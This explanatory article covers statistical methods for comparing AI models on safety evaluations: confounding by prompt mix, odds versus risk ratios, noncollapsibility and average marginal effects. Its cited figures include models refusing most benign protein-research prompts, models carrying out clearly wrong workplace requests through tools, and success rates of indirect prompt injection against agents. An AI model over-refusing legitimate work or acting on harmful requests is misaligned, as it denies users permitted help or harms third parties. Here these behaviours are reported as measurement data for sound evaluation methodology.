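# Average adjusted predictions and average marginal effects in safety comparisons of AI models

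## What can distort a comparison of two AI models on a safety evaluation?

Two AI models may have different rates of harmful responses or refusals because they behave differently, or because testers gave them different prompts. Raw rates can therefore mislead, so analysts need summaries such as average adjusted predictions and average marginal effects. They compute both from a regression, a formula that relates an outcome to several variables at once. An average adjusted prediction is the share of harmful responses or refusals that the regression predicts an AI model would give if it answered every prompt in a stated set. The average marginal effect is the difference between two AI models' average adjusted predictions, in percentage points.

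### From prompts to a rate

A safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts, called the evaluation sample. The AI model responds to each prompt, and a judge decides whether the response shows the behaviour of interest. The judge may be a person, a search for phrases such as "I can't", or another AI model following written instructions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 or 0. The outcome rate is the average of these values, so 30 harmful responses out of 1,000 give a rate of 3%.

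Testers usually use this rate to estimate how the AI model would respond to a wider range of prompts than the 1,000 they tested. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that two rates can be validly compared only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each rate measures its own probability well.

The yes/no outcome often hides a finer scale. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on 141 protein-design prompts at three levels of biological risk. For most of the models, three AI judges placed each response on a five-step scale from full compliance to no usable answer, and the majority label counted. The headline results reduce this scale to refusal or no refusal.

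A lower rate of harmful outputs is better on any set of prompts, but whether a high refusal rate is good depends on the prompts. A model should refuse a request for help with a weapon but not a student's question about how vaccines work. Weidener and colleagues ran a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned AI model should refuse, and both Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 refused in all 75 trials. On benign research prompts, however, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the time and Grok 4.20 only 3.0%. On the riskiest tier of the main benchmark, the figures were 100% and 81.7%, but those prompts keep a legitimate research framing, and it is debatable how many of them deserved a refusal. A single refusal rate over a mixed set of prompts combines appropriate refusals with mistaken ones. Developers therefore report refusals of harmless requests separately. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*,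 from August 2025, gives a rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1.

### An invented example

Suppose two AI models, A and B, each answer 1,000 prompts, once per prompt. Some prompts are mild, such as a question that touches on a sensitive topic, and others are severe, such as a direct request for dangerous instructions. The table gives the number of harmful outputs.

| | Mild prompts | Severe prompts | All prompts |
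|---|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 16 of 800 (2%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |
| AI model B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |

B does better than A on both mild and severe prompts, yet its overall rate is more than twice A's. A reader who saw only the last column would choose A as the safer product.

A model's overall rate of harmful outputs is the average of its category rates, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. This rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6% for A and 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.2% for B. B's overall rate is higher because severe prompts draw far more harmful outputs from both models, and they made up 80% of B's prompts but only 20% of A's. B has the lower rate in each category, so it would also have the lower overall rate if both models were averaged over the same mix of prompts.

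Prompt severity is a confounder in this comparison, meaning a variable that affects the outcome and is distributed differently across the AI models, and so distorts their raw difference. Both conditions are necessary. If A and B had received the same share of severe prompts, severity would still have affected the number of harmful outputs, but it would not have biased the comparison towards either model. If B had received longer prompts than A but length did not affect harm, the difference in length would not have distorted the comparison.

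Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical pitfalls, specifies that the variable used to divide the data must be a confounder and not a collider (a common effect of the variables under study). Severity meets this condition in the invented example because the testers fixed it before either AI model responded. A full reversal is the extreme case. Smaller imbalances can shrink or inflate a real difference, or produce an apparent one where none exists, and this can't be detected from the totals alone.

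### Odds, log-odds and the regression

With two categories, a table is enough to show the problem. Real evaluations may have dozens of categories with few prompts in each, in which case analysts usually use logistic regression, the standard regression for yes/no outcomes.

Logistic regression works on a transformed scale. If an outcome has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The log-odds, also written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −1.39. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which means that an analyst can add up the contributions of several variables without ever arriving at an impossible probability. For a comparison of AI models the formula is:

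logit(p) = intercept + AI-model term + category terms

In the invented example, the intercept is the log-odds of a harmful output from A on a mild prompt. The AI-model term is added when the response comes from B, and the category term is added when the prompt is severe. From the raw counts, A's log-odds are −3.89 on mild prompts and −0.85 on severe ones, and B's are −4.60 and −1.39, so B is lower by 0.70 on mild prompts and by 0.54 on severe ones. Because the formula has only one AI-model term for both categories, its estimate falls between these two gaps. The term is negative, which favours B, although the raw totals favoured A.

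The regression compares models A and B among prompts of the same category, which protects the comparison against differences in the mix of categories each model received. This works only for variables that the analyst has recorded and included. If some severe prompts are worse than others and B received the worst of them, the category term will not account for that difference.

Weidener and colleagues fitted a regression of this form to 12,684 responses. Their AI-model term indicated whether a response came from one of Anthropic's AI models, and their category terms covered eight task types and three risk tiers. NIST, the US standards agency, supported this approach in its February 2026 *New Report*, arguing that evaluations are more valid when evaluators use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

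### Where unequal prompts come from

Few testers would plan a comparison as lopsided as the invented example, but several ordinary practices tend to make comparisons lopsided, and the simplest is saving money.

A comparison can be distorted when the AI models answer different requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) studied how system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, change refusals in 13 AI models. Ten open-weight AI models answered 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, from the benchmarks HarmBench and XSTest. Three proprietary AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost more to run and answered only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest. The paper still ranks all 13 together by d′, a statistic that rises as an AI model refuses more of the unsafe requests and fewer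 of the safe ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 3.14 and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B with 3.02. Gemma's score includes 400 harmful HarmBench requests that the two AI models ranked above it were not given.

The shares of safe and unsafe requests do not distort d′ as they would a plain refusal rate, because d′ uses a separate rate for each type. The difficulty of the requests does distort it, and Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that the different sets of requests limit direct comparison. When they repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all 13 AI models had answered, the absolute values of d′ changed, but their main finding, that system prompts mostly alter the willingness to refuse, did not. This is to be expected, because that finding compares each AI model with itself on the same requests. The ranking across AI models is less well supported, and even the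 shared set contains only eight unsafe requests.

A revised benchmark can also distort the comparison when a developer compares a new AI model's rate with an older one's published rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which reported compliance rates ranged from 31% to 52% overall but reached 80% to 94% in certain categories. If a new version of the benchmark adds or drops such a category, the overall rate changes even though no AI model has changed.

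Red-teaming, in which people hunt for inputs that make an AI model misbehave, tends to create imbalance because attackers choose what to try next based on what has just worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 AI models. Participants switched freely between scenarios and between AI models, whose names the organisers had concealed. Three AI models could not process images and so faced only 29 of the 37 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave. Both conditions for confounding are present, because success rates also varied by setting: 2.51% for coding agents, 3.13% for agents operating a computer screen and 4.82% for agents using other software tools.

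Dziemian and colleagues still trust the ordering of the AI models. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, the number of attackers bore no clear relation to the success rate, and the order stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. These checks address how heavily each model was attacked, but they are less informative about which scenarios it faced. The mix of scenarios hardly matters for the models at the extremes. Claude Opus 4.5 had its worst result, 1.1%, in the computer-use setting, so no mix of the three settings could bring it near the 8.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would remain the most vulnerable even without computer use. In the middle of the table, where rates are close together, a different mix could change the order.

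Imbalance can also appear after the test, when responses are dropped. Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring the rest. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in two datasets, each with 120 responses from each of three AI models, half about Americans and half about North Koreans. Every confirmed refusal came from Llama 3.1, which refused in 63 of its 120 responses in one dataset and 91 in the other. In the second dataset, discarding refusals left Llama with 27 responses about Americans and 2 about North Koreans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral kept 60 of each. A comparison of average bias scores would then be between Llama responses that are nearly all about Americans and responses from the other two models that are split evenly between the groups.

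Filters run by the provider can have even larger effects. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a test of hidden logic puzzles unrelated to safety, found that content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 items, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600. Wording also mattered, as Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 items in formal notation but accepted some of the prose versions. One remedy is to count a blocked response as a refusal, as Weidener and colleagues did. This allows the models to be compared on the same prompts, but the refusal rate then describes each model together with its provider's filters.

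Logs of real traffic offer the least control, because users decide which AI model receives which request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from 15 deployed AI models to estimate how much a refusal lowers the chance that a user sends another message. The study measures engagement rather than harm and compares refused with answered conversations, but the confounding works in the same way. For the AI model Koala-13b, the raw gap was 21 percentage points. After adjustment for the content of the prompts, it fell to 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. AI models refuse risky prompts more often, and the people who send these prompts tend to leave early whatever the response. Kireyev also found that a refusal by one fixed version of GPT-4o lowered engagement by 7.6 points on general traffic and by 2.9 points on a pool with extra risky prompts, and warns against ranking AI models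 across pools.

Testers can avoid this problem by replaying one fixed sample of real prompts to every AI model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100,000 prompts drawn at random from a filtered portion of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. The mix of prompts can't explain these differences because every model received the same ones.

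### When prompt category cannot confound

The general form of this remedy is the fully crossed design, in which every AI model answers every prompt the same number of times. *RefusalBench* gave each of 141 prompts to each of 19 AI models five times, and only six of the 13,395 responses were lost to timeouts.

In a fully crossed design, prompt category does not confound the comparison. The overall difference between B and A is the sum, over all categories, of w × (B's rate − A's rate), where w is the category's share of the prompts. Each w is the same for both models, so a model with the lower rate in every category must also have the lower rate overall, and the reversal in the invented example cannot occur. The shares still affect the size of the difference, but the category terms in the regression by Weidener and colleagues had almost no imbalance to correct.

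It is easy to overlook the requirement that each AI model give the same number of answers. In many attack studies, a prompt counts as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time. Over 392 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98%. An AI model that faced 392 attempts per prompt would therefore look far less safe than an identical one that faced a single attempt.

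Even when two AI models are given the same test prompts, other conditions, such as the system prompt, may differ. Gupta and Tanwisuth found refusals in 20.8% of responses under system prompts that put refusal first, compared with 15.5% under the other kinds. Partly for this reason, Weidener and colleagues gave all 19 AI models the same one-line system prompt.

The judge is harder to equalise, because the same judge may make different errors on different AI models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected rate as

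observed rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

where the true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their illustration two AI models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for one AI model, the observed rate is 46%. If the figures for the other are 90% and 30%, its observed rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and adjusting for prompt category would not remove it. There are real cases of this kind. Claude 2.1, for instance, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harm, an error they seldom made with other AI models.

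Small changes to a judge can greatly change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the instructions to a single AI judge. Testers who add an AI model to an existing comparison therefore need to keep the judge unchanged, as well as the prompts. Weidener and colleagues could not use their original judges for Nemotron 3 Super, a late addition from NVIDIA, because one of those judges was also an NVIDIA product. They had a different pair of judges score the model and left it out of the regression.

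## Why does a logistic regression coefficient not show how large a difference is?

In the invented example, the negative AI-model term shows that B did better than A. The term's size is much harder to interpret because it is a difference in log-odds, and the same difference in log-odds can mean a few extra harmful outputs or a very large number of them.

Analysts usually report the exponential of the coefficient, the odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. The two main alternatives are the risk ratio, which divides one rate by the other, and the risk difference, which subtracts one rate from the other and is given in percentage points (pp). B's rate is only 1 pp lower than A's on mild prompts (1% against 2%) but 10 pp lower on severe prompts (20% against 30%). Yet B's odds ratio against A is 0.49 on mild prompts and 0.58 on severe prompts,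 which makes B's advantage look slightly larger on mild prompts.

### One odds ratio at four base rates

Calculating a second group's rate from an odds ratio also requires the base rate, which is the rate in the comparison group. If the base rate is 5% and the odds ratio is 3, the base odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, and the second group's odds are three times that, or 0.158. The probability is odds/(1 + odds), which gives 0.158/1.158 = 13.6%. The table repeats this calculation for four base rates.

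| Base rate | Rate after applying an odds ratio of 3 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 pp | 2.99 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 pp | 2.73 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 pp | 1.50 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 pp | 1.03 |

The coefficient is the same in every row, about 1.10, but it corresponds to roughly 2,000 additional harmful outputs per million prompts in the first row and 250,000 in the third.

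The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same coefficient can correspond to very different changes in probability. For a small change in a predictor, the change in the probability p is approximately the coefficient times the change in the predictor times p(1−p). This last factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Norton and Dowd, in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (2018), accept the odds ratio when a researcher only wants to test the direction of an effect, but they generally prefer average marginal effects for its size.

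### Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal in the first row of the table, which may be why people so often treat them as interchangeable. *RefusalBench* shows what can happen when they differ. Its prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share the same task and differ only in their target: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a serious pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use). The eight task types range from predicting a protein's structure to designing an enzyme.

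Weidener and colleagues compared the task types using only Anthropic's models and only benign prompts, with structure prediction as the reference. They write that enzyme design is 45.5 times more likely to be refused, but 45.5 is an odds ratio. The models refused 83.6% of enzyme-design requests and 10.1% of structure-prediction requests, so refusal was 8.3 times as likely for enzyme design.

| Task type | Refusal rate | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
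|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction (reference) | 10.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 pp |
| Protocol design | 25.0% | 2.97 | 2.5 | 14.9 pp |
| Binder design | 33.9% | 4.56 | 3.4 | 23.8 pp |
| Sequence design | 48.3% | 8.33 | 4.8 | 38.2 pp |
| Enzyme design | 83.6% | 45.53 | 8.3 | 73.5 pp |

A quick check would have exposed the mistake. No refusal rate can exceed 100%, so no task can be more than 9.9 times as likely to meet a refusal as one with a rate of 10.1%. The two ratios are linked by

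odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − base rate) / (1 − other rate)

For enzyme design the last factor is 0.899/0.164, or about 5.5, which accounts for the entire gap between 8.3 and 45.5. It also explains why the gap between the two columns widens further down the table. From sequence design to enzyme design, the refusal rate rises by a factor of 1.7, while the odds ratio rises by a factor of 5.5.

Norton and Dowd give the usual rule of thumb that the odds ratio and the risk ratio differ significantly once the base rate exceeds about 10%. But a low base rate doesn't guarantee that the two ratios are close, because the gap between them also depends on the other rate. In *Lumen-bench*, a test of AI models that can operate software tools, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) found that under one system prompt Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully on 1.23% of requests in English and 40.22% in Hindi. The base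 rate is far below 10%, yet the odds ratio is 54 and the risk ratio is 33.

Odds ratios below 1 can mislead in the same way. On borderline prompts, Anthropic's models refused 35% of requests to write bioinformatics scripts and 100% of all other requests. Weidener and colleagues report an odds ratio of approximately 0 for this contrast. A reader who mistook that for a risk ratio would wrongly conclude that the models almost never refused scripting requests.

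The main result of *RefusalBench* is an odds ratio of 21.03 for refusal by Anthropic's AI models compared with all the others in the regression, after adjustment for task type and risk tier. The interval around this estimate is wide. Weidener and colleagues interpret the ratio as the effect of using Anthropic's deployed service, including any filters, and not as a property of the models alone. They also publish the refusal rates by tier, which are used to calculate the other columns below.

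| Risk tier | Anthropic | Others | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% | 30.9 pp | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% | 76.6 pp | 5.6 | 68 |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% | 74.8 pp | 4.0 | infinite |

The odds ratio is 21.03, but in this table Anthropic's models were between three and six times as likely to refuse as the other providers' models. A researcher planning benign work who applied that odds ratio to the other providers' refusal rate of 12.9% would predict a rate of 76% for Anthropic, far above the actual 43.8%. The single coefficient combines three very different gaps, one of them infinite on the log-odds scale because Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt. When Weidener and colleagues left out the dual-use tier, the odds ratio fell to 12.91.

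The rates depend on what counts as a refusal, and *RefusalBench* uses two definitions. The 25.2% for other providers on dual-use prompts matches a count of direct refusals plus empty or off-topic answers. The model-by-model results instead count direct refusals plus indirect ones, which deflect or answer a narrower question. Switching from the first definition to the second would raise the 25.2% only to 25.9%, but it raises GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use rate from 31.0% to 42.1%.

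### Why adjustment changes an odds ratio when nothing is confounded

In *RefusalBench*, with the three risk tiers weighted equally, Anthropic's models refused about 79% of prompts and the others about 18%, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 17. Adjusting for task type and risk tier raises the odds ratio to 21, although one would expect no change because the benchmark is fully crossed.

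This happens because odds ratios are noncollapsible, meaning that an odds ratio changes when we add a predictor of the outcome to the regression, even if that predictor is perfectly balanced between the groups. We can derive this from a small table in which two more invented AI models, C and D, each answer 100 mild and 100 severe prompts.

| | Mild prompts | Severe prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
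| Harmful outputs from C | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Harmful outputs from D | 50 of 100 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Risk difference | 40 pp | 40 pp | 40 pp |
| Risk ratio | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Odds ratio | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.4 |

On mild prompts the odds are 10/90 for C and 50/50 for D, so the odds ratio is 9. On severe prompts the odds are 50/50 and 90/10, and the odds ratio is also 9. Across all prompts they are 60/140 and 140/60, and the odds ratio is 5.4. Fitted to the same 400 responses, a regression would give an odds ratio of 9 with a category term and 5.4 without one. The risk difference is 40 pp in each category and overall. The risk ratio varies by category, but its overall value lies between the two category values, whereas the overall odds ratio is lower than the odds ratio in either category.

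This happens because pooling averages probabilities, whereas the coefficient is measured in log-odds. C's log-odds are −2.20 on mild prompts and 0 on severe ones. Their average, −1.10, corresponds to a rate of 25%, but C's average rate is 30%. D's average log-odds correspond to a rate of 75%, but its average rate is 70%. Both average rates are closer to 50%, so pooling shrinks the gap in log-odds from 2.20 to 1.69, even though the gap in rates stays the same.

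The original models A and B show the same effect once their prompts are balanced. If each had answered 500 mild and 500 severe prompts at the rates given earlier, A's overall rate would be 16% and B's 10.5%. The overall odds ratio would be 0.62, which is closer to 1 than the odds ratio in either category (0.49 and 0.58).

*Lumen-bench* is a much larger example. Bonás and colleagues wrote 108 workplace requests that are clearly wrong, such as hiding evidence from a court or filtering out job applicants by sex. They gave them to 30 AI models in five languages, with six variants of social pressure and two system prompts. Each model was tested on 6,480 cases, for a total of 194,400. The models had 21 ordinary office tools, and another AI model judged whether their tool calls carried out the harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text. One system prompt told the models to evaluate requests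 carefully and refuse harmful ones. The other, called neutral, omitted this instruction.

The harmful-action rate was 2.76% with the instruction and 13.64% without it. That is a difference of 10.9 percentage points, a risk ratio of 4.9 and an odds ratio of 5.6. The regression, which includes terms for AI model, language, type of wrongdoing and social pressure, gives an odds ratio of 11.47.

Neither a difference in outcomes nor a difference in the AI models included explains this doubling. The rates and the regression measure the same outcome: Bonás and colleagues publish rates of the regression's outcome for each of the six pressure variants, and the averages of these are exactly 2.76% and 13.64%. The regression omits three AI models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, because they never acted harmfully and would have had infinite coefficients. Without them, the two rates become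 3.07% and 15.16%, and the unadjusted odds ratio rises only from 5.57 to 5.65.

Confounding cannot explain the rest, because every AI model received every request under both system prompts, apart from 32 malformed responses. That leaves noncollapsibility, and the conditions for it are strong because the AI-model terms predict the outcome very well. Over both prompts together, harmful-action rates among the 27 remaining AI models ranged from 0.05% for GPT-5-mini to 46% for Qwen3-14B. The effect of the system prompt may also differ between AI models, in which case 11.47 is also a compromise between those different effects.

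Both odds ratios are correct, but the larger, adjusted one compares the odds for the same AI model, language, type of wrongdoing and pressure, while the smaller one compares the odds across the whole panel. Bonás and colleagues carefully distinguish an order-of-magnitude rise in the odds from a several-fold rise in violations. Applying the adjusted odds ratio of 11.47 to the overall rate of 2.76% would greatly overestimate the violation rate under the neutral prompt, giving 24.6%, nearly twice the observed rate.

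### Coefficients from different regressions

If one odds ratio can double without any change in behaviour, comparing odds ratios from two regressions is risky. Social scientists have worked on this problem for decades, usually by imagining a continuous tendency behind the yes/no outcome. Applied to an AI model, the idea is that each response has some degree of harmfulness, and the judge marks it as harmful once it passes a threshold:

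tendency = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Nobody observes this tendency, so its units are arbitrary. Logistic regression sets the scale by fixing the variance of the error at π²/3, about 3.29, so it estimates β/σ rather than β, where σ reflects how much variation the included predictors leave unexplained. Predictors that explain more of the variation make σ smaller and the coefficient larger.

Mood, in *Logistic Regression* (2010), gives an approximate formula for the coefficient of x₁ when a second predictor, uncorrelated with the first, is missing:

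estimated coefficient = β₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² × variance of x₂))

The fraction is always below 1, so leaving out such a predictor shrinks the coefficient towards zero. Mood tested this with 1,000 simulated datasets in which the true coefficient was 1 and x₂ had a variance of 1. When the missing predictor had a coefficient of 0.5, 1 and 2, the estimate averaged 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61 respectively. The formula predicts 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, so it slightly underestimates the shrinkage.

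The average marginal effect is far more stable. In another of Mood's simulated datasets, adding an uncorrelated second predictor raised the odds ratio from 1.87 to 2.73, while the average marginal effect went from 14.3 to 14.2 pp. In Norton and Dowd's simulation of 10,000 observations, adding two independent predictors raised the odds ratio for one variable from 2.72 to 38.66, but its average marginal effect only moved from 19.7 to 20.3 pp.

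This undermines a common robustness check, in which an analyst adds control variables one at a time and takes a steady odds ratio as evidence against confounding. Adding a strong predictor should move an unconfounded odds ratio away from 1, so a steady one may mean that confounding in the opposite direction cancelled the movement. Mood points out that a move towards 1 is still informative. The new variable must then be correlated with the original one, because the change of scale pushes the odds ratio away from 1.

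The same problem arises when regressions with identical predictors are fitted to separate groups. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) showed that a difference in unexplained variation can make two groups' coefficients differ even when the underlying effects are the same. Suppose an evaluator fits one regression to English prompts and another to Hindi prompts, and the system prompt has a larger coefficient in English. The system prompt may have a larger effect in English, or the other predictors may explain more of the variation in the English outcomes. The evaluator can't tell which from the coefficients alone. For similar reasons, 21.03 in *RefusalBench* and 11.47 in *Lumen-bench* don't show that a change of provider matters about twice as much as a change of system prompt. The outcomes, prompts and AI models all differ, and only the *Lumen-bench* regression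 has a term for each AI model.

How much of this applies to AI evaluations depends partly on whether the evaluator believes the hidden tendency exists. Kuha and Mills (2018), in *On group comparisons with logistic regression models*, distinguish two concerns. One arises when analysts treat the regression as an estimate of a model for an unobserved continuous response, and the other when they compare regressions with each other. An evaluator who cares only about whether a harmful output occurred can ignore the first concern but not the second, because the table for C and D involves no hidden tendency and still gives odds ratios of both 5.4 and 9.

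### The case for odds ratios

One advantage of odds ratios is symmetry. If an analyst counts compliance instead of refusal, an odds ratio of 3 becomes exactly 1/3. Risk ratios lack this property. In the last row of the first table, refusals rise from 95% to 98.3%, a risk ratio of 1.03, which looks negligible. But compliance falls from 5% to 1.7%, a reduction of nearly two-thirds, which is probably the more important description for dangerous requests. The risk difference is also symmetric, at 3.3 pp in either direction, so symmetry is a reason to prefer odds ratios to risk ratios, but not to risk differences.

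*In Defense of Logit* (Allison, 2017) adds that odds have no upper limit. If one AI model refuses 60% of prompts, another cannot refuse twice as many, but its odds of refusal can be two or ten times as high. Linear regression can also predict impossible rates, which logistic regression cannot. In Allison's example, a linear regression for diabetes among 10,335 people, the published coefficients imply a probability of about −1.5% for some 20-year-old men. This is a good reason to fit a logistic regression but a weaker reason to report odds ratios, because the same regression also yields valid probabilities. Allison recommends software that calculates effects from those probabilities.

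Odds ratios also stay the same under certain kinds of selective sampling. Suppose reviewers of the invented example keep all the harmful outputs from severe prompts but, to save time, only one in ten of the harmless ones. A then has 60 harmful and 14 harmless outputs, and B has 160 and 64. The apparent harmful-output rates are now 81% and 71%, which are useless as estimates of the true rates, but the odds ratio is still 0.58. Medical researchers rely on this property in case–control studies, which recruit people with and without a disease in proportions the researchers choose. Norton and Dowd criticize the odds ratio but consider it the right measure for these studies.

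The most disputed claim is that an odds ratio found at one base rate will hold at another. Allison expects odds ratios to be more stable across times and populations than differences in probability. In the diabetes data, the logistic regression gave no evidence that the odds ratio between Black and other respondents changed with age, but in the linear regression the difference in probability grew from 0.4 pp at age 20 to 7.4 pp at age 74. Allison prefers the logistic description because it is simpler, though someone planning clinics would want the linear one. The invented models A and B fit Allison's argument well, since their odds ratios are similar for mild and severe prompts while the differences are 1 and 10 pp.

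Doi and colleagues made the argument for medicine in 2022. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) summarises it as follows: studies with widely varying base rates can share a common odds ratio but not a common risk ratio, because rates cannot exceed 100%. The mathematics is correct, since a risk ratio of 3 at a base rate of 40% would imply a rate of 120%. But this shows only that a constant odds ratio is possible, and data are needed to determine whether odds ratios are constant in practice. Xiao and colleagues replied that perhaps no measure is portable across base rates. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) quotes their advice to report effects at given base rates alongside the overall effect.

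The published AI evaluations support the reply more than the original claim. Across the benign and borderline tiers of *RefusalBench*, the risk ratio between Anthropic and the others goes from 3.4 to 5.6, while the odds ratio goes from 5.3 to 68. In *Lumen-bench*, removing the instruction to refuse raised harmful actions from 0.51% to 6.79% on requests that test sycophancy (an odds ratio of 14.2) and from 3.84% to 14.35% on requests about whistleblowing (an odds ratio of 4.2). Noncollapsibility may explain some of the gap between those two odds ratios, since each figure pools 30 very different AI models. Even when an odds ratio holds for a new product, the developer needs that product's base rate to work out how many more harmful outputs to expect.

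## How are average adjusted predictions and average marginal effects calculated?

A fitted logistic regression includes the base rates that its odds ratios leave out, so it can predict a probability for any combination of AI model and prompt category, including combinations that were rare in the test. Five steps turn these predictions into adjusted rates and a difference in percentage points.

1. Fit the regression to all the responses.
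2. Copy the whole dataset once for each AI model. In A's copy, change the AI-model label on every row to A and leave everything else, such as the prompt's category, as it was.
3. Use the regression to predict a probability for every row of every copy.
4. Average the predictions within each copy. The result is that AI model's average adjusted prediction.
5. Subtract one average from another. The result is the average marginal effect.

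In symbols, let p̂(m, xᵢ) be the predicted probability for AI model m on row i, where xᵢ stands for the other variables recorded on that row, and let N be the number of rows in the original dataset. Then

average adjusted prediction for m = (1/N) × Σ p̂(m, xᵢ)

average marginal effect of B against A = (1/N) × Σ [p̂(B, xᵢ) − p̂(A, xᵢ)]

### The adjusted difference between A and B

The regression for the invented example had a single AI-model term for both categories. We can let the gap between the models differ by category by adding an interaction, which here is a term that applies only to B's responses to severe prompts. The regression then has four coefficients: an intercept of −3.89, an AI-model term of −0.70, a category term of 3.04 and an interaction of 0.16. For B on a severe prompt, they add up to −1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 20%. The regression reproduces all four observed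 rates exactly because it has as many coefficients as there are combinations of AI model and category.

The 2,000 rows include 1,000 mild prompts (800 from A and 200 from B) and 1,000 severe ones.

| | Rows in each copy | Predicted rate for A | Predicted rate for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000 | 2% | 1% | −1 pp |
| Severe | 1,000 | 30% | 20% | −10 pp |
| Average | 2,000 | 16.0% | 10.5% | −5.5 pp |

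B looked worse by 8.6 pp in the raw rates, but on the pooled prompts, half mild and half severe, it is better by 5.5 pp, or 55 fewer harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts. This estimate has an uncertainty interval and would change with a different mix of prompts.

The regression without the interaction gives rates of 16.1% and 10.6%, and the difference is again −5.5 pp. The match is exact here because B's mix of prompts mirrors A's. In most datasets, the two regressions give slightly different answers.

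Williams (2012), in *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions*, describes predicting each row's probability under each label, subtracting one from the other, and averaging the differences over all the rows. This gives the same answer as subtracting one average prediction from the other. The same is not true of ratios. B's average rate divided by A's is 0.66, but the average of the two category ratios, 0.50 and 0.67, is 0.58. Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python*, caution that averages of such ratios rarely have a useful interpretation. An analyst who wants a risk ratio should therefore divide one average rate by the other.

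Anyone who builds the interaction column by hand must recalculate it when changing the labels in step 2, because it equals 1 only when the AI model is B and the prompt is severe. If the column keeps its original values, the regression applies B's interaction term to rows now labelled A, and the difference comes out at −7.2 pp. Williams describes a large error of this kind in a regression for diabetes that included both age and age squared. An older Stata command set age to 70 but left age squared at the sample average, so it predicted a 37.3% chance of diabetes for an otherwise average 70-year-old, instead of the correct 10.3%. An interaction also has no marginal effect of its own, because it cannot change while the variables that define it stay fixed.

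### Numeric predictors and the word "marginal"

An AI model's label can only switch from one value to another, but a numeric predictor such as parameter count can change by any amount. Analysts then have two options. One is the average slope, which follows from the steepness of the logistic curve at each row:

average slope = (1/N) × Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × coefficient

The other is a finite change: predict every row at its observed value, predict it again after a stated increase, and average the differences.

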